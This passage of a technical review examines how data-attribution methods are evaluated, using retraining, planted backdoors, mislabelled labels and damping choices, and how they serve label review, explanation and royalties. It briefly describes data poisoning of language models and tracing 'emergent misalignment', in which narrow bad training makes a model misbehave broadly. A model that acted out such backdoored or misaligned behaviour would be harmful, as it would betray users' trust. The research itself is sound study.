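with the outputs of single models. If the two variances are equal, this is 0.71. Training five models per subset and averaging their outputs raises it to 0.91, but takes five times the computation. An LDS of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the variation between seeds. MAGIC avoids this limit by predicting the result of one fixed training run, which may be part of the reason its correlations were so much higher than those of other methods.

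Deng and colleagues checked how much the LDS varies. They recomputed it using models trained from five different seeds and, separately, using five sets of random subsets. The results hardly changed, except for methods with scores close to zero. This suggests that 50 models are enough to compare methods, but it doesn't show how much higher the scores could have been without noise.

Because the LDS uses ranks, it also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Heidari and colleagues point out that multiplying every prediction by 100 wouldn't change the score. Someone who wants to know whether removing a supplier's emails would raise the error rate by 1% or by 10% needs a test that measures how far the predicted change is from the actual one.

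### Planting a cause

A researcher can create an effect with a known source instead of removing data and looking for an effect. The researcher adds unusual training examples, trains the model once, checks that it has learned the planted behaviour, and then sees how high the attribution method ranks those examples. K and Søgaard, who rejected leave-one-out influence as a gold standard, proposed judging attribution methods by how well they find poisoned training data.

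A backdoor is one kind of planted cause. The researcher adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training pictures and labels them all with the same wrong class. If the model then gives that class to any picture with the patch, it must have learned this from the altered pictures. A shortcut is similar, except that the labels are correct. If many training pictures of one fruit have a coloured box in the corner, the model may rely on the box instead of the fruit.

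Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) used both ideas in *quanda*, a paper on a toolkit for testing attribution methods. They added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate pictures in the Tiny ImageNet collection, added 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball", and fine-tuned an image classifier on the result. Their shortcut test can leave out test pictures on which the box probably didn't affect the prediction. The panda test uses only sketches that the model classifies as basketballs. Without such checks, a method could fail a test because the model never learned the planted behaviour.

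Planted examples are usually rare, so the AUC can be high even when the ranking is poor. Suppose there are 100 planted pictures among 100,000, and a method ranks 1,000 ordinary pictures above all of them. The AUC is 0.99, but someone who checks the top 1,000 pictures finds no planted ones. Bareeva and colleagues therefore use the area under the precision-recall curve. For each planted picture, one can calculate the share of planted pictures among those ranked at or above it, and the area is roughly the average of these shares. In this example it is about 0.05.

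Researchers can insert facts or opinions into a language model's training data. Earlier sections described invented entities with made-up properties, false answers that swapped one country for another, and instructions slanted against Joe Biden. An advantage of invented facts is that they can't have appeared in the model's earlier training data.

An experiment by Li, Le and colleagues, who looked for the sources of a picture's subject, style and background, lacks that advantage. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 pictures, with 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They then generated new pictures that combined the three, such as a particular creature in a particular style on a beach, and counted the 20 beach pictures as the true sources of the beach. Different parts of the network were best at finding the sources of style and of background. But Stable Diffusion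 had almost certainly learned to draw beaches before this fine-tuning, so the 20 pictures may have had little to do with the beach in a new picture. The test is therefore better evidence of which gradients help to find similar content than of where the model learned that content.

### Why planted causes can be easy to find

A strong trigger can make a test much easier than ordinary attribution. In a linear classifier, the gradient dot product of two examples is a factor comparing their residuals times a factor comparing their inputs. Suppose the words two emails share give an input factor between 0 and 4, and a trigger word adds 9 when both emails contain it. If the residual factors are equal, every planted email ranks above every ordinary email for a test email with the trigger. If the trigger adds only 0.25, most of the planted emails are mixed in with the ordinary ones in the ranking.

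A search for the trigger word would pass the first of these tests just as easily, without using the model. The same may be true of a program that looks for yellow boxes. Labels alone can also narrow the search. If 200 panda sketches are labelled "basketball" along with 500 genuine pictures of basketballs, a scorer that ranks everything with that label first puts the sketches among the top 700 pictures. A planted-cause test is more convincing if it includes, for comparison, scorers that use only the inputs or only the labels.

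Ordinary influence is also spread over more examples. A filter's decision about a normal invoice may depend slightly on thousands of emails, while its response to a trigger depends on the 50 emails containing that trigger. A method could find the 50 planted emails and still rank emails almost at random for the normal invoice. The slanted instructions about Joe Biden had no fixed trigger, and both methods that Panda and colleagues compared ranked many of them below the top fifth.

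Planted examples cause the behaviour as a group, but each one may have little influence. If 100 pictures contain a yellow box, removing one of them probably leaves the shortcut in place. Exact leave-one-out influence could therefore rank an unusual but unaltered picture above all 100. A planted-cause test would count this as a failure, although the ranking is correct by the leave-one-out definition. Retraining without the whole group can show that the group caused the behaviour, but not how much influence each member had.

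The quanda documentation lists the LDS as its only ground-truth test. It groups the shortcut test with the class and mislabelling tests, which measure usefulness for a particular task, and lists the panda test among the heuristics.

### Whether methods that win on proxies win on retraining

Deng and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same nine methods. They summarised the results as − (about as good as chance), + (better than chance) or ++ (much better). The "Mislabelled" column gives the AUC for finding wrong labels by self-influence. The first four rows are influence functions that differ in how they handle the inverse Hessian.

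| Method | LDS, linear model | Mislabelled, linear model | LDS, neural networks | Mislabelled, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse | ++ | ++ | − | − |
| Conjugate gradients | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| LiSSA | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Arnoldi | + | ++ | − | + |
| TracIn | + | ++ | + | + |
| Gradient dot product | + | ++ | + | + |
| Gradient cosine | + | − | + | − |
| Representer points | + | ++ | − | + |
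| TRAK | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |

TRAK did best on both tests for neural networks, which is the clearest sign that the proxy can be used to identify the best method. The table gives little evidence about how well the proxy ranks the other eight methods, because in 22 of their 28 pairs the two methods have the same mark on at least one of these tests. The tests rank four of the remaining six pairs in the same order, and all four include the influence function with the full inverse. They rank the other two pairs in opposite orders, and both include the gradient cosine, which can't pass the self-influence version of the mislabelled-example test.

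Arnoldi and representer points show the risk of relying on wrong-label detection as a proxy. On neural networks, both found wrong labels better than chance, but neither predicted the results of retraining. On the linear model, the proxy was too easy to separate good methods from the best ones, since eight of the nine methods got the top mark for finding wrong labels, while only four got it for LDS.

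TRAK's win may also be partly due to the number of models it used. Deng and colleagues averaged its calculations over up to 50 independently trained models, which reduces the noise from any one seed. On the logistic regression, TRAK with only one model did worse than the influence functions. The marks also combine results from different data. For ResNet-9, a mid-sized image network, the LDS comes from pictures of cats and dogs, while the mislabelling results come from all ten classes of CIFAR-10.

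Li, Le and colleagues' results for TracIn and TRAK, each with and without learned weights, let us compare the two tests numerically. On the vision transformer, both tests rank the four scores in the same order. On ResNet-18, they differ only in how they order the top two, whose LDS values are very close. The tests therefore agree on 11 of the 12 pairs. This agreement is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four versions of two related scores on two networks. In most of the pairs, one score is an improved version of the other or both have had the same improvement.

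Neither comparison includes the same-class test, and the indirect evidence for that test is worse. In Hanawa and colleagues' experiments, the gradient cosine did far better than the influence function on the same-class test. The order was reversed on Deng and colleagues' logistic regression, where the influence function was among the best methods on both leave-one-out correlation and LDS, and the gradient cosine got a lower mark on both. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Hanawa and colleagues' averages include other datasets and neural networks, but it fits the argument that a correct influence score can fail the same-class test.

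The toolkit paper by Bareeva and colleagues does not fill this gap. Its software includes the same-class test, the mislabelled-example test, planted causes and the LDS, but its published experiment left out the LDS. The experiment also used only one model for TRAK and only the last layer for two other methods, and the researchers warn that both choices lower the quality of the scores.

There is some evidence that relevance tests can disagree with retraining. In DATE-LM's test with false answers, two methods had almost the same relevance scores, but retraining without each method's top examples had very different effects.

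Even tests based on retraining can disagree. Heidari and colleagues used datamodels to predict the effect of removing one of 24 groups of data, and of removing every group that taught a required step. The table gives the typical error in the predicted change, so lower is better.

| Datamodel | One group removed | All groups for one step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.56 | 3.70 |
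| Additive | 1.18 | 2.74 |
| Tensor train | 0.56 | 1.40 |

The first datamodel uses only the number of groups left. It predicted the effects of single removals about as well as the tensor train, a compact formula that allows for interactions among many groups, and much better than the additive datamodel, but it was the worst of the three on joint removals. Removing one group usually changed little because the model could learn the same step from other groups, so a datamodel that predicted small changes did well on single removals. The two tests rank the same datamodels differently, so a proxy can't agree with both.

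Some evidence thus supports using the mislabelled-example test to reject methods that do no better than chance, and expecting a clear winner on that test to do well on LDS too. There is no good evidence that the test can rank the methods in between.

### Choosing settings without retraining

These comparisons also depend on each method's settings. Deng and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best result. This fairly compares what the methods can achieve, but a user without retrained models couldn't know which setting to choose.

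Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of the influence function. TRAK compresses gradients into shorter lists of numbers. Longer lists keep more information, yet in earlier experiments they sometimes lowered the LDS. Wang and colleagues found that longer lists need more damping, and that with enough of it they raised the LDS. A comparison that used the original settings could therefore have mistaken a poor choice of damping for a weakness in the method.

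They propose a way to choose the damping constant $\lambda$ without retraining. It uses the gradient $g$ of the model's output for a test item and the matrix $F$, the average of the products of each training gradient with itself, which stands in for the Hessian. From these they calculate

$$t_k = g^{\top}(F + \lambda I)^{-k} F g \qquad\qquad \xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\, t_3}}$$

For each candidate value of $\lambda$, they average $\xi$, which is always between 0 and 1, over a set of test items. They then choose the $\lambda$ that brings this average closest to 0.5. When $\xi$ is low, directions in which the loss is nearly flat still have a large effect on the calculation, and when it is close to 1, damping has nearly removed that effect.

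Suppose two directions have curvatures of 10 and 0.01, and the test gradient is (3, 1). Then $\xi$ is 0.21 with a damping of 0.1, 0.50 with 0.3, and 0.95 with 1. The procedure would choose 0.3.

The theory only partly justifies the value of 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, more damping raises a smoothed version of the LDS as long as $\xi$ is smaller than another quantity. Computing that quantity requires retraining, so they use 0.5 in its place, which they chose because it worked in their experiments. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, since $\xi$ changes quickly in that range.

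They tested the procedure in six settings, with models ranging from logistic regression to a network that generates music. The chosen damping generally gave a much better LDS than no damping, and was often close to the best possible. The procedure also worked for TRAK, which the theory doesn't directly cover. A simpler rule, setting the damping to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of $F$, worked in some settings but failed in others.

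This allows damping, an important setting, to be tuned on a model that is too large to retrain many times. It doesn't check whether the resulting scores are good, since it would recommend a damping value even for a method with a low LDS at every value. Wang and colleagues also judged the settings only by LDS, so a different damping might be best for finding mislabelled examples or planted causes.

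### Small models as stand-ins

Another way to save computation is to compare methods on a small model, where retraining is feasible, and use the best one on a large model. This works only if the methods rank in roughly the same order on both.

Deng and colleagues' results suggest that this often fails when the models are of different kinds. Influence functions were among the best methods on a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters. On a neural network with about 110,000 parameters, trained on the same digits, the LDS of most methods fell sharply and TRAK did best. On three larger networks, TRAK was the only method with an LDS clearly above chance, and most versions of the influence function needed too much time or memory to run. A researcher who tested only the logistic regression could have chosen a method that didn't work on the larger networks.

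Settings don't transfer reliably between models either. Wang and colleagues found that for the small digit network, the best scores came from the model after five passes through the training data. For ResNet-9, scores taken at that stage had a poor LDS. They don't know why more training sometimes makes the scores worse, so there is no rule yet for adjusting this setting to a new model.

Deng and colleagues' largest network has only about 13 million parameters, roughly 600 times fewer than a language model with 8 billion. Even if results agreed between small and medium-sized networks, they might not hold for a model that large.

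Some evidence suggests that results stay consistent when only the fine-tuned part of a model changes in size. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on news articles with LoRA matrices of six sizes, training on every combination of eight groups of data with three seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs. At all six sizes, simpler datamodels estimated Shapley and similar values better than tensor networks did, averaged over different amounts of training data for the datamodels. However, the underlying language model was the same each time, so this doesn't show that results from a small language model apply to a large one.

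Researchers can also keep the large model and reduce the number of items or groups to remove. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on documents that linked sports to kinds of music. They divided 40 of the documents into ten groups and trained on 88 different combinations of groups, plus eight repeat runs with other seeds. An additive datamodel fitted to some of these results explained 58% of the variation in the others, and the best tensor-network version explained 73%. They measured effects for a model of realistic size with 96 fine-tuning runs, but only for groups of four documents and only for what the model learned during fine-tuning.

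## What the proxy tests support in real deployments

A company can use influence scores for its spam filter to find suspicious labels for a person to check, explain why the filter blocked an invoice, look for the data behind an unwanted behaviour, delete that data, or pay the people who supplied training data. These uses depend on different claims about the training data, so a proxy test that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

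| Decision | What has to be true | Closest proxy | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send labels for human review | Wrong labels are much more common among the flagged examples than elsewhere | Mislabelled-example test | Expert review of a random sample |
| Explain one prediction | The examples shown affected this prediction | Same-class or relevance test | Retraining without those examples |
| Trace an unwanted behaviour | The behaviour came from these examples | Relevance test or planted cause | Retraining without them, and without an equal number of random ones |
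| Remove data to change behaviour | Deleting the whole group will change the behaviour enough, without doing damage elsewhere | Planted cause, if the real data resemble it | A trial deletion that also measures other behaviours |
| Pay or credit data owners | Each owner's share has the right size, and nobody can easily inflate it | None | Retraining without whole catalogues, with several seeds |

### Sending labels for human review

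The mislabelled-example test is the proxy test closest to finding label errors in practice, but experimenters usually flip 10% or 20% of the labels, and a real dataset may contain far fewer errors.

Suppose a method flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. If the company has 10,000 emails and 2,000 of them have wrong labels, the method flags 1,600 of those and 400 of the other 8,000. A wrong label is then behind 80% of the flags. If only 100 labels are wrong, the method flags 80 of them and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 14% of the flags are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the labels is wrong, and the method flags a share $r$ of the wrong labels and $f$ of the right ones, then

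$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Wrong labels in 10,000 | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The AUC can be the same in all three rows.

The flags in the last row are still useful to a reviewer. Checking the 575 flagged emails finds 80 errors, while checking 575 random emails finds about six. But if the company deleted the flagged emails without checking them, it would lose 495 correctly labelled emails along with the 80 mislabelled ones. For 80% of the flags to be right at this rate of labelling errors, the method could flag only 0.2% of the correct labels instead of 5%.

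Medicine is an obvious place for this kind of review. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, cite an estimate that up to 10% of manually labelled medical images may have the wrong label. They find suspicious labels by tracking each image's loss during training, and propose that senior physicians review those images. This method doesn't need influence scores, so a hospital that wanted to use them would first have to show that they find errors the losses miss.

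Test conditions can also favour the influence method in ways a hospital couldn't copy. Jørgensen and colleagues' method worked much less well on chest X-rays than on digits. For the digits, they tried several network designs and chose the one that reacted most clearly to flipped labels, which they could do because they had a clean copy of the data for comparison. A hospital has one set of labels, with an unknown number of errors, and wants to check the network it already uses.

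The kinds of error are usually unknown too. Zhu and Cangelosi tested self-influence by changing 10% of the labels at random, and they recommend it for deciding which labels to check first in large datasets. Real mistakes could include a whole batch that one employee misunderstood, outdated labels, or emails that fit neither class. Reviewers who check only the flagged emails learn how many flags are right, but they also have to check some emails at random to estimate how many errors the method missed.

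### Explaining one prediction

Suppose a company's email filter blocks an invoice, and a customer asks why. If the company's method for estimating influence has passed only the same-class test, the company can show the customer similar emails from the training data, but it can't claim that those emails caused the filter to block the invoice.

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to explain a model's output with a few training examples. By the study's measure of relevance, choosing the examples that DataInf or LESS scored as most helpful did no better than choosing at random, and only choosing the least influential examples did better. The study's explanation is that a model can also learn from contrasting examples, much as K and Søgaard would argue. The result doesn't show whether the scores were accurate.

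Many datasets also have no classes to compare. A company could group its customer-service transcripts by topic and use the topics as classes, but a poor result might then come from bad grouping. For a small model, testing the explanation directly is simpler. The company can retrain the spam filter without the ten emails it plans to show, retrain it without ten random emails instead, and repeat both with a few seeds. If the filter is just as likely to block the invoice in both cases, those ten emails don't explain the decision, at least in the sense of being needed for it.

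### Tracing an unwanted behaviour to its data

Tracing a behaviour to training data requires knowing that some part of the data caused it. Sindlinger and colleagues met this requirement by training language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words and word fragments), then retraining them without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or stated certain facts. They tested influence methods only on items that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong.

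The results depended heavily on the property being traced. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a word-overlap search found the right kind of sentence every time. The influence methods did better than word overlap on most other properties, but their best result for facts was 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France.

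Even a perfect tracing method can fail if the model doesn't need the sentences that support a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia. The model learned about 660 of them. When they trained it without the supporting sentences, it got only 261 of those 660 wrong. It got the rest right, so the removed sentences weren't necessary for those facts, even as a group. The filter may have missed some supporting sentences, or the model may have worked out the answers from other text. The researchers used a single seed, so some of the 261 losses may be due to chance.

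A claim about a group of examples is easier to support. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to look for sentences that help a language model learn a grammatical rule without showing the rule directly. The researchers retrained models without these sentences, and also without a matched random group of the same size. In all 75 pairs of models, accuracy fell further without the influential sentences than without the random ones. They also retrained without sentences chosen by word overlap, a useful control that shows whether the influence method was needed.

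Some unwanted behaviours have no single wrong answer to trace. One is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For such behaviours, the Bergson library from Quirke and colleagues generates several answers, has another language model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and attributes the grades to the training data. In 2025, Jaburi and colleagues used this method to choose data to remove, then retrained the model. Misalignment fell at least as much as when they chose the data with the WildGuard classifier. The retraining supports the claim that the chosen data contributed to the behaviour, but a company with a suitable classifier might do about as well without influence scores.

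Tracing behaviour to training data is harder when a model went through several stages of training, such as web text first, then instructions, then rewards for good answers. Influence can vary a great deal even within one stage. Wang and colleagues, who developed the data value embedding, estimated the influence of each batch on a language model with 410 million parameters. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long period, and gradually rose towards the end. An ordinary influence function does not account for this timing.

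Companies often search only the instruction data, because it is much smaller than the web text. Some instruction will always rank first, even if the behaviour came from the web text. A planted-cause test on the instruction data can't reveal this problem, because the experimenter has put the cause in the data being searched.

### Removing data to change behaviour

A company may know that some examples contributed to a behaviour and still not know whether deleting them would stop it. Similar examples may remain in the data, and retraining may also change other behaviours.

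Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without those tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, about twenty times the 0.003 increase from removing a random 10%. They give one figure for each, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between seeds.

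Standard influence functions have done much less well. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports an experiment that used them to find the training data that made a small language model, Pythia-160M, produce toxic text. Researchers removed between 1% and 50% of the training data, highest-scoring examples first, and retrained the model from scratch. Removing 10% of the data or less lowered toxicity by at most 10%.

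Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four language models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to score the fine-tuning examples for their effect on this behaviour. One example that scored as helpful was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a reply that declined to give one. They then retrained the models with the top or bottom 2.5% of the ranked examples either deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of those predicted.

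Rewriting the replies in the top-ranked examples while keeping the same questions changed the behaviour much more than deleting those examples did. It also had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples, so the ranking did contain useful information. But the ranking didn't support the claim that deleting the top examples would weaken the behaviour. A company that wants to change its model may have more success correcting these examples than removing them.

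Part of the problem is that influence functions can badly underestimate the effect of a removal. In the example with four points and a line, the influence function was wrong about (4, 8) because it counted the resistance of the point being removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct this by dividing each example's predicted effect on the parameters by the share of the resistance that would remain without it:

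$$\text{rescaled shift} = \frac{\text{predicted shift}}{1 - h}$$

Here $h$ is the example's own share. For (4, 8) it is 16/30, and the influence function predicts that removing the point lowers the slope by 0.053. Dividing by $1 - h$, which is 14/30, gives 0.114, exactly the amount the slope falls on retraining.

The correction matters most when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Rubinstein and Hopkins refitted logistic regressions on five datasets after removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. One dataset was the Enron spam collection, with 4,137 emails and 3,294 parameters. The rescaled predictions were close to the actual changes, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. Ordinary influence functions also underestimated the effect of removing a picture of a car that the researchers had deliberately labelled "truck". A company that relied on them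 could therefore dismiss a harmful example.

Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, because the method still adds up the effects of single examples. As Hammoudeh and Lowd note, removing a group of related examples generally has an effect at least as large as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The experiments cover only logistic regression, so they don't show how well rescaling works on deep networks.

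### Paying or crediting data owners

To find wrong labels, a method only has to rank them near the top. Fair payment also requires scores that are proportional to the contributions. Suppose one musician's songs contributed twice as much as another's, and a method ranks them correctly but gives them scores of 10 and 1. Payments based on those scores would give the first musician five times too much relative to the second. The proxy tests in the previous sections wouldn't reveal this error, because they depend only on the order of the scores. The LDS might, because it adds up the scores, but it can also miss the error because it compares only the ranking of the sums.

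Paying data owners also requires choosing a definition of influence, and accuracy tests can't show which definition is fair. For example, two owners who supply the same song might each get nothing under leave-one-out influence but would split the credit under the Shapley value.

Generative music has made the question urgent. In *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a court found copyright infringement in songs that a music model had memorised and reproduced, though the judgment isn't final. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* that influence estimates aren't yet reliable enough to set royalties, because verifying them would require retraining the model, which is rarely feasible at scale. They also cite evidence that the same training tracks can rank as most influential for very different outputs.

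They propose recording which music a user gives the system as input, and paying the owners of those recordings. This is much easier to check than influence, because testing a changed input only requires generating the music again. When the researchers replaced the recording that sets an instrument's sound, the output's similarity to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89. They also searched the training data for songs that the system had reproduced without a record of their use, and found few. All but one of the researchers work for Neutune, the company that makes the system. Their approach does not determine what to pay the owners of the other music the model trained on.

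*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) takes the opposite approach, basing payment on influence estimates while allowing for their noise. It suggests scoring each owner's whole catalogue instead of each song, and comparing several attribution methods before choosing one. Suppose every song has a true effect of 1 and its estimate is typically off by 2, with independent errors. For an owner with 100 songs, the total should be 100 and is typically off by about 20. For an owner with four songs, the total should be 4 and is typically off by about 4, so that owner could easily get double the right amount or nothing. Scoring whole catalogues therefore helps large owners most, and it doesn't remove errors shared by all of an owner's songs.

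*TrueMuse* (2026) provides a planted-cause test for music, a benchmark of models fine-tuned on known sets of songs. Methods that compare a generated piece with the training songs by similarity gave results that varied considerably between settings. Doing well on the benchmark would show only that a method can find the right set of songs, not that it can determine what share of the payment each song deserves.

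The owners usually can't check the scores themselves, since they don't have the model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a stand-in model on the same data and used its scores instead. This worked fairly well when the stand-in had the same type of architecture as the real model, even at a different size. It failed when the architecture types differed, even when the researchers could train the stand-in to imitate the real model's outputs. They assumed full access to the training data, which a musician is unlikely to have.

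When payments depend on attribution scores, data suppliers have a reason to manipulate them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, showed that a supplier can raise its payment to between 185% and 643% of what it should be by making small changes to its data. One of their attacks exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to give unusual examples high scores. This tendency also helps a method do well on the mislabelled-example test, so a company that uses that test to choose an attribution method might choose one that is easier to exploit.

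Whoever trains the model can also manipulate the scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, altered the training of simple image classifiers so that a chosen training picture would rank first. This worked for 64% to 88% of the pictures they tried, depending on the dataset, and reduced test accuracy by no more than 3%. They left the influence calculation unchanged, so anyone who repeated it on the finished model would get the same false ranking. An auditor would need access to the training process or its logs to detect the change. The proxy tests don't protect against either kind of manipulation, because they assume nobody has altered the data or the training to change the scores.

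### A checking procedure

Before relying on influence scores, a company can run five checks. The early ones need little computation, and a bad result may make the later ones unnecessary. Some checks require retraining. If the full model is too large to train more than once, the company can run these on the fine-tuning stage or on a smaller model with the same architecture.

1. Compare the scores with simple baselines on the same proxy test. For wrong labels, the baseline is training loss. For text, it is word overlap and representation similarity, and for data with classes, it is a scorer that uses only the labels. If a baseline does as well, the result is no evidence that the method measures influence, and the company can save computation by using the baseline.

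2. Compute the scores again with a randomised, untrained version of the model. If the result on the proxy test is just as good, it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. This can easily happen. In their study of limited access, Zhang and colleagues found that scores from untrained models were still informative on a range of tasks. Such scores may help with choosing data, but they can't explain why one particular trained model made a mistake.

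3. Train the model with several seeds and compare the top of each ranking. If an email is among the ten most influential in one run and near the middle in the others, the company can't claim that this email reliably affects its filters. It might still have affected the filter now in use. To test that, the company has to repeat the original run exactly, leaving out only the email.

4. Have experts check a random sample of real examples. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 errors. Suppose 24 of them fall in the part of the ranking that the company plans to review. The method then finds about 80% of real errors, although with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. If only five fall in that part, a good score on artificial errors doesn't carry over to the company's own data. For a harmful behaviour, the equivalent is a set of past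 incidents whose cause the company has already confirmed.

5. Retrain at the largest scale the company can afford, once without the examples it plans to act on, once without an equal number of random examples, and once without those chosen by the best baseline. With three seeds each, and three runs on the full data for comparison, this takes 12 training runs. If the behaviour changes no more than it does after random removal, deleting those examples isn't worthwhile, whatever their scores were on the proxy tests. If it changes only as much as it does with the baseline's choices, the influence method has added nothing. The company should measure the model's other behaviours in the same runs, since a deletion that stops the filter from blocking invoices may also let more spam through.
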